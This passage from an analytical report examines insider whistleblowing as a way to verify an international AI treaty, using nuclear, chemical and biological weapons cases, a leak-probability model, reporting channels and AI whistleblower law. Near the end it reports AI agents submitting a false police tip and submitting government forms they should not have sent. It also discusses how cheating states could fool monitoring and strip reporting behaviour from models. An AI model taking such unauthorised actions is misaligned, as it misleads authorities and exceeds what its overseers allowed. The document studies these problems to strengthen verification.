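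0.175 × 20.9 × 24 × 242 ≈ 21,200 grams, or about 21 kilograms a year.

Some of the buttons that Vanunu counted at Dimona may have contained old plutonium, which the plant was recasting for new warheads, so he may have counted correctly without knowing that some of the material was old. He also said that Dimona enriched uranium with lasers and centrifuges, but he had no access to the areas where this supposedly took place. Anyone who receives an insider report therefore needs to separate what the witness saw from what the witness, or a journalist, inferred from it.

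Israeli agents seized Vanunu in Italy on 30 September 1986, five days before the article appeared. A court tried him in secret, convicted him of treason and espionage, and sentenced him to 18 years in prison, 11 of which he spent in solitary confinement. Since his release in 2004, Israel has forbidden him to leave the country or speak to foreigners. *40 years later* (Hall, 2026) reports that the ban was still in force this September. Police have rearrested him several times, once over a television interview.

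Vanunu changed what the public knew, but not Israel's official position. Others had suspected an arsenal, but *Israel's nuclear ambiguity* notes that he was an identifiable source, and that Israel's prompt action against him showed how seriously it took his story. Two days before JTA's *Peres Israel Adheres to Policy of Not Introducing Nuclear Weapons* (1986) appeared, Prime Minister Shimon Peres repeated to the cabinet that Israel would not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the region. Israel still neither confirms nor denies having them. In November 2026, new American research described further construction at Dimona, according to The National's *Nuclear Israel in the spotlight* (2026).

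Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon's secret history of the Vietnam War, held Vanunu up in *Statement on Behalf of Mordechai Vanunu* as a real example of Rotblat's idea, one of few he could find in the first 35 years of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Vanunu fits the idea only partly when judged by the four questions. He knew about the weapons through his work and accused his own state, but he went to a newspaper, and no law gave him a right or a duty to do so. Israel had never joined the treaty, so its weapons did not violate it and no international body had the authority to inspect Dimona. According to Mian and colleagues, Vanunu said at his trial that he had wanted to force Israel to admit to the programme and open it to inspection. He was a whistleblower trying to bring about verification where none existed. The court treated him as a spy, although he had given his evidence to the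 press.

### Mirzayanov and the unlisted nerve agents

Vil Mirzayanov spent more than two decades at the Moscow institute that developed Soviet chemical weapons. Part of his job was to measure traces of nerve agents outside the plants so that the institute could remove them before a foreign intelligence service detected them. He came to believe that the generals in charge of the programme were deceiving the world about their readiness to give it up.

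In October 1991 he published an article in a Moscow newspaper. It attracted little attention, but he lost his job soon afterwards. In September 1992 he and another chemist, Lev Fedorov, tried again in *Moscow News*. They disclosed that the institute had created a nerve agent more toxic than any in existing arsenals, and that the work had continued while Moscow was negotiating a worldwide ban, the Chemical Weapons Convention. The agent belonged to the family now known as Novichok. Diplomats in Geneva had finished drafting the convention weeks before the article appeared.

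Security officers arrested Mirzayanov in October 1992 and held him for about eleven days. Prosecutors charged him with disclosing state secrets, which supported his story because it implied that the secret programme existed. His closed trial began in January 1994, and the authorities jailed him again when he refused to take part. Scientists abroad campaigned for him, and the prosecutors dropped the case that March. He later emigrated to the United States.

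The disclosure affected policy slowly. Russia signed the convention in 1993 and ratified it in 1997, but never declared a Novichok programme. The convention bans every toxic chemical that a state intends as a weapon, but its routine declarations and inspections centre on lists of named chemicals, and the Novichok agents were not on them. Mirzayanov printed their structures in a 2008 memoir, *State Secrets*. A leaked cable shows that in 2009 the US State Department told its diplomats to avoid discussing the book. One good reason for caution was that a published formula can help someone make the agent. In 2018, attackers used a Novichok agent in the English city of Salisbury against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain. The convention's members agreed to add such agents to the lists in November 2019, 27 years after the article in *Moscow News*.

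Mirzayanov also blew the whistle through the press. When he published, the convention had not yet opened for signature and its inspectorate did not exist. Unlike in Vanunu's case, governments later built a system that could have used his information, but for two decades they made little visible use of it. An accurate report can reach every government concerned without leading any of them to act.

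### Four people who might know about an AI violation

Suppose a company is secretly training a model beyond the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations. A thousand Nvidia H100 chips, each performing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach that limit in roughly a month. Four people might come across part of the project.

A training engineer can say how large the run is and which methods it uses. Telling the inspecting body is whistleblowing, and under a Rotblat clause it would also be a legal duty. Most courts would call it spying if the engineer gave the same information to a rival government. The press is a riskier outlet here than it was for Vanunu, because an article explaining a banned training method would teach it to readers, much as Mirzayanov's formulas might have done. The engineer may also have helped to break the ban, and reporting the violation would then mean admitting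 to a part in it.

An electrician at the data centre also learns through work, but sees the equipment and not its purpose. A thousand H100s draw about 700 kilowatts before cooling, which an electrician would notice in a building supposed to be a warehouse. The smallest cluster that the draft would regulate has just over 16 chips and draws about 12 kilowatts, which would seem normal in a small workshop. An electrician who reports the undeclared building to an international body is exposing an employer. One who tells the police that a neighbour runs computers all night is an informant, and the neighbour may have done nothing illegal.

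A chip broker knows who bought the hardware and where it went, though the buyer may be a front. The broker would probably report to a customs or export-control agency, which has power over both the broker and the customer, so this is closer to informing than to whistleblowing. Self-interest could make such reports common. Jamal Khaer Ibrahim, the Malaysian contributor to the *Bulletin* debate, described how the authorities investigated a Malaysian engineering firm in 2004 over parts for Libya's uranium-enrichment programme. Partly as a result, Malaysia passed a strict export-control law in 2010. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that its heavy penalties could give professionals in such industries a reason to help with verification even if they care little about disarmament. A broker who is part of the smuggling has a reason to stay silent, unless the law rewards whoever confesses first.

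An outside analyst doing open-source investigation can find large buildings, power lines and cooling equipment in commercial satellite images, and one who lives abroad can publish the findings with little fear of the accused state. But the images do not show whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or serving one that the treaty allows.

For a project of this size, the four could correct and complete one another's accounts. In the small, unconventional project that hardware checks are most likely to miss, only the engineer would have much to report. An employer looking for the source of a leak there would have few people to suspect.

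## How likely it is that someone inside will speak

Melman expected that one talkative person among tens of thousands would expose a secret missile force. An AI project might involve a few hundred people or only a handful, so its chance of staying secret depends on how many of them know about the violation and how willing each one is to report it. A simple formula combines the two. If n people know, and each independently has a probability p of reporting in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year is

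1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here 1 − p is one person's chance of staying silent for the year, and raising it to the power n gives the chance that everyone does. The values of p below are illustrative. The last row represents a small group whose managers have vetted each member for loyalty.

| People who know | Chance that each reports in a year | At least one report within a month | Within a year | Within five years |
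|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1% | 15% | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| 20 | 1% | 2% | 18% | 63% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 4% | 18% |

The figures for one month matter because a cluster of a thousand H100 chips could exceed the MIRI draft's training limit in about that time. A later report might still lead to punishment, but by then someone may have copied the finished model.

### Loyalty, fear and compartmentalisation

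The formula treats each person's decision as independent of the others'. Colleagues on a secret project have the same employer and often the same beliefs, and the same people can punish all of them, so they tend to stay silent together.

Suppose that in half of all 200-person projects, each person has a 2 per cent chance of reporting in a year, while in the other half everyone believes in the work and nobody would ever report it. The average is still 1 per cent, but the chance that a given project produces a report is 49 per cent, down from 87 per cent when everyone has the same 1 per cent chance. The higher chance per person in the first half adds little, because somebody there would almost certainly have reported anyway. Making the projects ten times larger would raise the figure only to 50 per cent. The secret rearmament of Weimar Germany, as Melman described it, was close to the second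 kind of project.

Fear can have the same effect. When an employer dismisses one suspected leaker, everyone who hears of it becomes less likely to report. Attitudes can also shift together in the other direction, for instance if staff come to think their project is dangerous. A project that has kept its secret for five years could therefore lose it in a month, which the formula would not predict.

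Compartmentalisation reduces the number of people who know enough to report. If 200 people work on a project but only 20 know what it is for, the chance of a report within a year drops from 87 to 18 per cent. Managers also choose the 20, and if they pick people who are a fifth as likely to talk, the chance drops to 4 per cent.

### What exposed secrets reveal about the odds

The best-known attempt to estimate p from real cases is *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016). Grimes wanted to show that a faked moon landing or a hidden cure for cancer would have involved too many people to stay secret. In his model, leaks occur at random, they happen more often when more people are involved, and a single leak exposes everything.

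Grimes estimated the leak rate, p, from three American scandals. The National Security Agency (NSA) ran the PRISM programme of internet surveillance for about six years before Edward Snowden revealed it. The Public Health Service withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis at Tuskegee, Alabama, for about 25 years. The FBI kept using unsound forensic evidence for about six years after a scientist in its laboratory began to complain. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and calculated p from that. PRISM and Tuskegee both gave about 4 in a million per person per year, and the FBI case gave about 245 in a million.

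With the lowest of these values, Grimes calculated that a group could have at most 1,257 members to keep its risk of exposure below 5 per cent for ten years. Journalists widely reported this as proof that big conspiracies fail, but the same numbers are discouraging for an AI treaty. If 200 people know about a violation, his formula gives a chance of exposure in one year of less than 0.1 per cent with his lowest p, and about 5 per cent with his highest. The 1 per cent in the table above is about forty times his highest p.

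Grimes's estimates are low partly because he chose assumptions that favoured the conspirators. In the PRISM case, he counted 30,000 people, the NSA's entire staff. If only 300 of them knew about the programme, p would be a hundred times larger, and at that rate a project with 200 informed people would have roughly an 8 per cent chance of exposure in a year. A p based on a whole workforce is therefore misleading for a small group in which everyone knows the secret.

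Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, makes this objection and another that would bias the estimate in the opposite direction. Grimes studied only secrets that came out, which makes people look more likely to talk than they are, and nobody can count the secrets that were kept. Grimes acknowledged this possible bias but thought his high estimates of how many people knew each secret more than made up for it. He may be right, but three cases are too few to tell.

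Some other criticisms matter less here. In *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, the science writer Robbins (2017) pointed out a calculus error. When Grimes allowed for conspirators dying, his curves showed the total probability of exposure falling over time, which is impossible because a secret stays exposed once it is out. Robbins found that correcting this barely changed the conclusions, because the periods were too short for many people to die. In a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes (2021) used a formula that correctly adds up the risk as the number of participants changes.

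Hagen also discusses an objection by the philosopher M Dentith, who noted that none of the three whistleblowers had taken part in the wrongdoing. Each had come across it while working for the institution involved. This counts against Grimes's account of how conspiracies fail, but it helps an inspecting body, because n can include colleagues who are likely to find out about a violation and have no guilt of their own to hide.

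David Coady, another philosopher whom Hagen cites, observes that many conspiracies need to stay secret only until they have achieved their purpose. A state that cheats on an AI treaty may likewise accept a high risk of exposure in the third year if it expects to have what it wants by the end of the first.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union kept a very large secret for much longer than Grimes's model would suggest. In April 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons, while already breaking the ban. A secret 1971 order had called for the creation of Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation and became the larger part of the weapons programme.

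The best description of the programme's size came from Kenneth Alibek, formerly Biopreparat's first deputy director. He told the US Congress that he had been responsible for about 32,000 employees at 40 facilities, and that more than 60,000 people had worked in the whole programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s (Alibek, 1998, *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations*). They had stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of plague and smallpox.

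Nobody defected from the programme until Pasechnik did in 1989, 17 years after the Soviet Union signed the convention. If 60,000 people had known the secret throughout, Grimes's lowest value of p would have given an even chance of exposure within about three years and a 97 per cent chance within 17. The programme was smaller at first, but an average of 30,000 people would still have given an 86 per cent chance over the 17 years. Either Soviet staff were even less likely to talk than Grimes's lowest value implies, or most of them did not know what they were part of.

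*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016), which draws on interviews with former Biopreparat scientists, supports both explanations. The state classified the programme more highly than its nuclear weapons, because a treaty now forbade it, and created a special clearance for those who needed to know. Even Biopreparat's managers did not learn how their superiors made the main decisions. Such secrecy was common in Soviet government. The American negotiator Arthur Dean, whom Portnoy quotes, wrote in 1966 that even high officials knew only part of the picture.

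The KGB also gave the scientists a reason to be loyal by telling them, in compulsory briefings, that the United States was still developing germ weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. In fact, President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, and reporters had watched its weapons being destroyed. Some of the scientists found the briefings crude, but Zilinskas thinks others may have believed them. A government that broke an AI treaty could tell its engineers the same story about a rival. The engineers would be harder to deceive if the inspecting body could show them convincing evidence that the rival was complying.

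Western governments did suspect a violation. In 1979 anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military germ-weapons plant. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the cause remained in dispute for years, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. No one from inside had come forward to explain the outbreak.

Pasechnik could explain much more, because he had run one of the institutes. The Irish Times' *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons* reports that he described a network of secret laboratories, disguised as a commercial organisation, that worked on diseases including anthrax, plague, smallpox and Ebola. The Spectator (1993) quoted a Russian deputy foreign minister who called the programme "one of the best guarded secrets of the old Soviet Union".

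Alibek defected in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. He added details that only a senior manager could have known, such as a plan to pass off genetic engineering of smallpox and related viruses as vaccine research. He said that his colleagues had hidden what evidence they could from the American and British inspectors who visited in 1991. Those inspectors already had Pasechnik's information, so even an excellent insider report did not guarantee that they would see everything.

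Both men came from the civilian side. As of 2016, according to Zilinskas, none of the military officers and officials who ran the programme had spoken publicly about it except to deny that it existed or that it was meant for attack. Military scientists did let details slip to Biopreparat colleagues while working or relaxing with them, but the information went no further until some of those colleagues left the country or the Soviet state fell. People may be very unlikely to report a secret to an inspector even if they are quite likely to share it with a friend.

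### Who would know about an AI violation

The credits an AI developer publishes for a model give a first idea of how many people might know about the work. OpenAI credited 470 people on GPT-5, DeepSeek listed 199 for DeepSeek-V3, and Moonshot AI listed 168 for Kimi K2. For older models, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists 287 contributors to GPT-4, only 85 of them classed as core staff, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini.

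These lists are a poor measure of n. They leave out many people who could notice something, including data-centre crews, suppliers and, for GPT-4, the Microsoft staff who supported the infrastructure. They also include many people who work on one component and might never learn that the project as a whole breaks a rule. Companies also define "contributor" differently, so Gemini's long list does not show that Google's secrets are harder to keep than OpenAI's.

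Baker and colleagues take a more useful approach and ask which employees would have information about each kind of violation.

| Violation | Staff who would have information about it |
|---|---|
| A false declaration about a known training run or model | Researchers and engineers who worked on it; officials and executives who ordered it; specialists who fooled the monitoring equipment |
| Secret work in a known data centre | Researchers and engineers on the secret work, or on permitted work altered to hide it; officials and executives; specialists who fooled the monitoring equipment; staff who manage the computers |
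| A hidden data centre | Researchers and engineers; officials and executives; specialists who got round other checks; builders, maintenance crews and guards; suppliers of chips and energy; designers of the computer cluster; finance, purchasing and legal staff |

A hidden data centre has by far the most potential witnesses, although many would see only a building or an invoice. A false declaration has the fewest, and almost all of them would be taking part in the deception. A careful government might therefore prefer to cheat inside a data centre that inspectors already know about.

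Good technical monitoring makes that harder and also adds witnesses. To defeat a monitoring device, a government may need help from the few people who can find flaws in chips. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware-security researchers, including graduate students, and another estimated at least 200 in Europe. Changing the design of an existing chip would involve even more people, because manufacturers require several layers of approval and test for anomalies. Baker and colleagues suggest that an inspecting body could identify most of the leading researchers and give each of them an opportunity to report. That seems feasible for researchers who publish, but a government could train others in secret.

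The same researchers also propose a way to weaken compartmentalisation. Employees would see the parts of their employer's official declaration that concern their own work, and would tell the inspecting body whether those parts were accurate. For example, an engineer who used 2,000 chips in March could recognise that a declaration listing those chips as idle was false, without knowing what the work was for or that it broke a treaty. People who know a single fact that contradicts the declaration would become potential witnesses, so n would rise without anyone having to explain the whole project to them.

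It does less to raise p. Baker and colleagues concede that a state might have staff so loyal, and so compartmentalized in what they know, that every accomplice would lie. They also limit their analysis to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, so it does not cover a small team with an unusual method.

### Fewer people, more automation

AI systems are taking over some of the work now done by people who could report a violation. If automation cut the number of people who know about a violation from 200 to 20, each of the 20 would have to be almost ten times as willing to report it to keep the chance of a report at 87 per cent a year. They would probably be less willing, since a manager who needs only 20 people can choose them more carefully.

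Baker and colleagues expect that even if machines can do all the engineering, some people will still be needed to lead the organisation, build and repair the data centres, and oversee the systems in use. But some of these people would be more useful as witnesses than others. The leaders know the most and have the strongest reasons to keep quiet, while a technician who replaces faulty cables may have no idea what the computers are running. Automation would remove the engineers in between, who understand the work but did not choose its purpose.

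Automation may also help technical monitoring, because AI agents could do some of the checking. An inspecting body would then depend more on its instruments and less on people. It would lose a safeguard, since insiders can reveal that someone has tampered with the instruments.

### Could AI systems report violations themselves?

In a footnote, Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of "AI whistleblowers". A treaty could require developers to train every automated engineer to refuse to help with a violation and to try to report it. The idea is attractive because an AI system that writes the code for a forbidden training run has direct access to the evidence, and the government cannot threaten its family.

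A government that intended to cheat would probably remove this behaviour, or never build it in. Baker and colleagues reply that people would have to remove it, and that those people could report it. This is true, but there might be very few of them. If five vetted engineers did the work, and each had a 0.2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one did so that year would be about 1 per cent. An unaltered system would also need a way to get a message out of a data centre whose owner controls every connection.

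Copies of one AI model have the same training, so a flaw that leads one copy to overlook a violation will often affect the others. A thousand copies would therefore not count as a thousand independent witnesses, and n in the formula would be closer to the number of different models than to the number of copies. A treaty could require developers to use models from several companies, but a state that cheats could keep the models more likely to report violations away from its secret work.

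AI systems can also report things that never happened. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks and carry them out on randomly chosen webpages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in a form there indicating that it might have information about one of the cases (Anderson, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, 2026). In a separate incident, an Anthropic model submitted forms to an undisclosed government website when it should have stopped before sending them.

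Anthropic informed the Philadelphia police on 7 October, more than eleven weeks after the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable.

The model had not found any wrongdoing and had no instructions to look for it, so the case is poor evidence of how well a system trained to report treaty violations would do. It does show that an AI system can send the authorities a false tip when nobody meant to deceive them, and that its developer may take weeks to tell them. If AI agents carried out a million jobs a year under a treaty and sent a baseless report in one out of every 100,000, the inspecting body would receive ten false accusations a year, and it might wait much longer than a year for one true report from a person.

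## Channels through which a watched employee can report

Under a treaty between rival powers, the inspected state may control the phone, computer, post and movements of a person who wants to report a violation. Its security service can install software on the person's laptop that copies a message before it is encrypted, or point a camera at the screen. Baker and colleagues note that the usual tools for private communication were not designed for people in this position. Encrypted web connections, and networks such as Tor that hide who is talking to whom, protect a message as it crosses the internet, but they don't stop the state from reading it as the person types.

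If the state sees an engineer contact the inspectors, it may also be able to guess why without reading the message. A good channel therefore has to hide who reported as well as what they said.

### Early designs

The first advocates of inspection by the people knew that phones could be tapped and letters opened. Portnoy collected their proposals for avoiding this surveillance, including one by Bowen, who had written about Soviet research in 1963.

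| Design | How a report would reach the inspectors | How the state could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Regular questioning (Bowen) | Inspectors question prominent scientists and engineers | Staff the secret project with people nobody has heard of |
| Telephone offices (Bohn) | Anyone can call anonymously from an office, despite wiretaps at home | Watch the door, or recognise the caller's voice |
| Walk-in offices (Szilard) | A reporter arrives with their family, makes a statement and receives asylum | Stop them at the door, or refuse to let them leave the country |
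| Household radios (Galtung) | Every home has a free transmitter tuned to the inspectors' wavelength | Jam the signal, or trace it |
| Ordinary post (Melman, Portnoy) | Citizens write to a published address, and inspectors send test letters | Open the letters and then deliver them, or stop only certain people's letters |

Portnoy thought the more elaborate schemes intruded on national sovereignty more than they needed to, and probably more than governments would accept. Inspectors could test the post by sending letters and treating any that went missing as evidence of a violation. If a state stopped one letter in ten at random, 50 test letters would give a 99.5 per cent chance that at least one went missing. If it stopped one in a thousand, inspectors would need about 3,000 letters for a 95 per cent chance.

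A state would probably be more selective than that. It could stop only letters from the 200 people on a secret project, and a test letter would reveal this only if it seemed to come from one of them. Inspectors also can't tell from a delivered letter whether someone has opened and resealed it. So although test letters are good evidence that the post is running, they are only weak evidence that it is safe to use.

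Galtung's radio came closest to letting an employee report without being noticed. If every home had one, owning one would not arouse suspicion, but the police could still trace the signal when someone switched it on.

### A visit that everyone has to make

Baker and colleagues extend this kind of cover to reporting itself. The inspecting body would secure a building, perhaps an office near the AI developer's own, and the treaty would require the state to send the relevant employees there periodically for brief visits. An engineer with something to report would go when their turn came, like everyone else. Every visit would last equally long, so its length would not reveal whether the employee had reported anything.

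Employees would also use the visit to check their employer's declarations. The developer would load a personal computer with information such as training code and records of how it divided its chips among projects. An employee would read it while a representative of each side supervised, seated so that neither could see the screen or keyboard. This would keep the inspectors from learning secrets and make it harder for the developer to intimidate the employee.

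The inspecting body could take only a cryptographic hash from the computer. This is a short string calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The inspectors would compare it with the hash of the declaration they had received elsewhere. A match would mean the developer had not given the inspectors a false version while showing its staff an honest one.

Governments and companies would accept such visits only if their other secrets stayed safe. Baker and colleagues would let an employee describe the suspected violation in general terms and give inspectors whatever they needed to investigate it, but not hand over model files, data or code. The two sides would agree beforehand on what the inspectors could ask and what they could tell the employee. The developer could then find out from its staff whether anyone had pressed them for trade secrets.

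The safeguard of letting an employer ask employees what the inspectors asked could undo much of the protection, because the employer can also ask what they answered. An employee who has reported a violation then has to lie to a manager or a security officer. The inspecting body might do better to record its questions, without the answers, and let the employer check the recording. This would work only if the questions did not depend on the answers.

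The inspectors could also expose a reporter by acting too soon. Suppose 200 employees visit in groups of ten, one group a week. If inspectors arrive at a hidden cluster just after one group's visit, the state has only ten suspects. Waiting until everyone has visited would raise that number to 200, but could take twenty weeks, long enough for a thousand-chip cluster to finish several forbidden training runs. Bringing everyone through in one week would shorten the wait but require more rooms and interviewers. Changing the schedule does little to protect the reporter if only five people knew what was in the report.

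A cheating state might leave those five people off the list of relevant staff. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors compare the list with publications and social media, check that its length is normal for the work, and test whether visitors know what someone in their stated job should know. An impostor, or a colleague who noticed that people were missing, could also report the deception. These checks suit researchers with a public record, but would probably miss a gifted graduate who went straight into secret work and never published.

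The list cannot include everyone. If each person made four 20-minute visits a year, a project of 200 people would need about 270 hours of interviewing. The chip manufacturer TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each have around 100,000 employees, and a company of that size would need about 133,000 hours, the work of more than 70 full-time interviewers. Baker and colleagues would concentrate on the most relevant staff and accept that some witnesses would never get a visit.

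Who runs the building where interviews take place also matters. The inspected state may suspect a rival's officials of coming to steal technology, and an employee may not want to confide in them. A neutral body would be easier to trust, but it would take longer to set up and would lack a major power's intelligence-gathering. Baker and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of third countries to conduct the interviews.

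Researchers disagree about how well these channels would work. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective, because they have strong precedents and can check many kinds of claims. Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear, since it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. The more cautious judgement seems right. Many of the precedents are domestic programmes, such as the US Securities and Exchange Commission's, and the people who use them rarely live under the control of the party they accuse. A secured building also makes reporting safer but does not give anyone a reason to report.

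### Interviews and lie detection

Inspectors can also learn of a violation from people who do not intend to report one. They can question employees separately about the same work and look for inconsistent answers. Suppose a developer declares that it used 4,000 chips in March, but the leaders of three teams separately say that they used 2,000, 1,500 and 1,500, for a total of 5,000. The teams may have shared some chips, but the inspectors now have a specific discrepancy to investigate. Employees can agree on a false story, but it becomes harder to keep consistent as more of them have to tell it.

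To protect secrets, Baker and colleagues would limit interviews to a narrow, agreed set of questions, but the state would then know which answers to rehearse with employees. Inspectors could preserve some surprise by choosing at random which permitted questions to ask each person. They could also hold the interviews during the compulsory visits, which would be a better setting than the one in the MIRI draft, where the employee's own government may oversee the conversation.

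A reliable lie detector would make interviews much more powerful, but none exists. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing one, and leave it off their list of research priorities, because of its potential for abuse. For example, a government could use it to suppress reporting by asking every engineer each month whether they had told the inspectors anything or begun to doubt the work. The government would have far more opportunities to use it on these employees than the inspectors would.

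### Channels that exist today

The closest existing equivalent to an inspecting body's channel is an online tool that the EU's AI Office opened in November 2025 for people who know about a company through their work. The office enforces the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, these people can anonymously submit reports in any EU language, attach documents, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The inbox improves on Portnoy's letters, which allowed no reply. Other members of the public have to use a separate form, which requires their identification and contact details, according to the Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*.

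AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, reports in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) that three staff members receive all reports and need the reporter's consent before they share identifying information with third parties. People outside the EU can use the tool, although European law may not protect them from retaliation. The Office promises to confirm receipt within seven days and normally to give an update on results within three months. AIWI advised on the tool's policies but says it cannot verify how well the protections work in practice. The European Commission gives no usage figures on its page about the tool.

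Many employees first raise a concern inside their own organisation. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, examined well-known whistleblowers in 15 industries. Half made their first report internally, but more than 80 per cent made their last one to somebody outside. Only 13 per cent reported anonymously, though Beri and Baker suspect that lists of famous cases leave out many who did. Reporting internally first is dangerous under a treaty if the company is helping its government to cheat, because an engineer who takes a worry to a manager is identified before the inspecting body hears anything. Regular visits might change this habit by making it routine for employees to raise doubts with inspectors.

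Company hotlines vary a good deal. Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* (2026) reports that California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to let certain safety staff report anonymously and to send them monthly updates. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), four of eight companies received full marks for anonymous two-way reporting and three received none. Only two scored any points for a channel run by an outside provider. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported that OpenAI already had an anonymous hotline in 2024, but Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the company's latest firings showed the risks of self-policing. Even a well-run hotline is little use for reporting a violation that the company's leaders ordered.

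Employees can take their concerns to a non-profit service instead of their employer. *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* (Jones, 2025) describes Psst, which stores encrypted accounts from worried technology workers and connects those with similar complaints. Volunteer lawyers advise them throughout, and the group can then approach a regulator, legislator or journalist together. This helps with a common cause of delay, which is waiting for others to come forward first. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, cites the former Uber executive Mark MacGann, who waited many months for other concerned colleagues to do so.

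Reporting as a group makes it harder to single out one person, but a security service could exploit the matching by having an agent deposit a plausible complaint and wait for a reply. Psst had only five employees in August 2025, so it could offer little protection against a national intelligence agency. Jones also mentions SecureDrop, which connects anonymous sources with journalists, and The Signals Network, which provides legal support, housing and mental health care. AIWI puts insiders in touch with volunteer lawyers and experts on AI.

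The online services depend on the reporter's own device. An engineer who opens the EU tool on a private phone is probably safe from an employer who can watch only the company's network. But a state with spyware on the phone can read the report as the engineer types it, and a state that controls the national network can block the page or record who visits it. Inspectors could adapt Portnoy's test letters by sending test reports from inside the country, which would reveal a general block but not tampering with a particular engineer's phone.

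The compulsory visit is the channel best suited to a person under that much control, but it works only if the state sends its staff. If the state stops sending them, the inspecting body sees the refusal at once, whereas it can learn little from the fact that nobody uses a website. Baker and colleagues think Tor and similar tools may still be enough for people whom the state does not watch closely. These might include a builder or a supplier's accountant who knows about a hidden data centre but would never appear on a list of relevant staff.

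## What protects AI workers who report today

An employee who sends a report undetected can still lose their job if the employer later works out who sent it. Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish people for certain reports, but they mostly provide remedies after retaliation has happened. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that the employee can usually sue or complain to an agency, and may win money or their old job back. No federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers in general in the United States. Congress has protected workers in particular industries, such as railways and food, so AI workers depend mostly on state law.

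### What such a law has to settle

A whistleblower protection law has to specify who may report, what they may report, to whom, how sure they must be, and what they can claim if their employer retaliates anyway. A report is protected only if it meets every condition, so an engineer who is right about a serious danger may have no case if the statute covers only reports to officials and the engineer told a journalist.

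California requires a reporter to have "reasonable cause to believe" what they report. Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide for legislators, that a similar standard is met if someone with the same expertise, in the same position, would believe the same thing. A reporter can therefore be wrong and still be protected. Illinois requires only good faith, which is easier to meet because it depends on whether the reporter was honest.

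A worker's protection also depends on what each side must prove, because few employers write down that they fired someone for talking to the authorities. Under California's AI law, SB 53, the employee has to show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

The main laws differ most in how they treat contractors and dangers that break no law.

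| Law | Who may report | What they may report | To whom | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code section 1102.5 | Employees in any industry | Violations of law | Government agencies, police, managers | In force |
| California SB 53 | Certain safety staff at frontier developers | Catastrophic risks, even lawful ones; violations of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers | In force |
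| New York Labor Law section 740 | Employees and contractors | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers to the public | Public bodies, supervisors | In force |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees in any industry | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers to the public | Government agencies, police, supervisors | In force; AI additions start on 1 January 2027 |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors and others with a work connection | Breaches of listed EU laws | Employers, authorities and, in some cases, the public | AI Act due to be covered since 2 August 2026 |
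| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees, contractors | Violations of federal law; substantial and specific dangers; security failures | Federal officials, employers | Apparently still a bill |

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Much of the demand for AI-specific laws goes back to May 2024, when news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign unusually broad agreements. The agreements barred them for life from criticising the company, even on the basis of public facts, and employees who refused to sign would lose shares they had already earned. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, later told a Senate committee that employees who signed also could not tell anyone the agreement existed.

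OpenAI quickly apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. A few weeks later, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter that called for a "right to warn" about serious risks. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) quotes the letter's main legal complaint, that ordinary protections cover illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

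OpenAI published its internal whistleblowing policy, but Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Mistral had not published theirs by mid-2025. A company's policy can be more generous than the law, for instance by covering contractors. But employees cannot compare policies they have not seen, and a company can usually change its policy.

The law on such contracts has changed less than the publicity might suggest. LawAI notes that American courts generally let adults sign away their rights. A court may refuse to enforce an agreement against a genuine whistleblower, but few employees want to be the test case. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) forbids companies to stop people from contacting it about securities violations, and lawyers for OpenAI employees filed a complaint with the SEC under that rule. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) reports that the SEC has since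 given the rule less priority. The clearest change is California's SB 53, which forbids contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports.

### California

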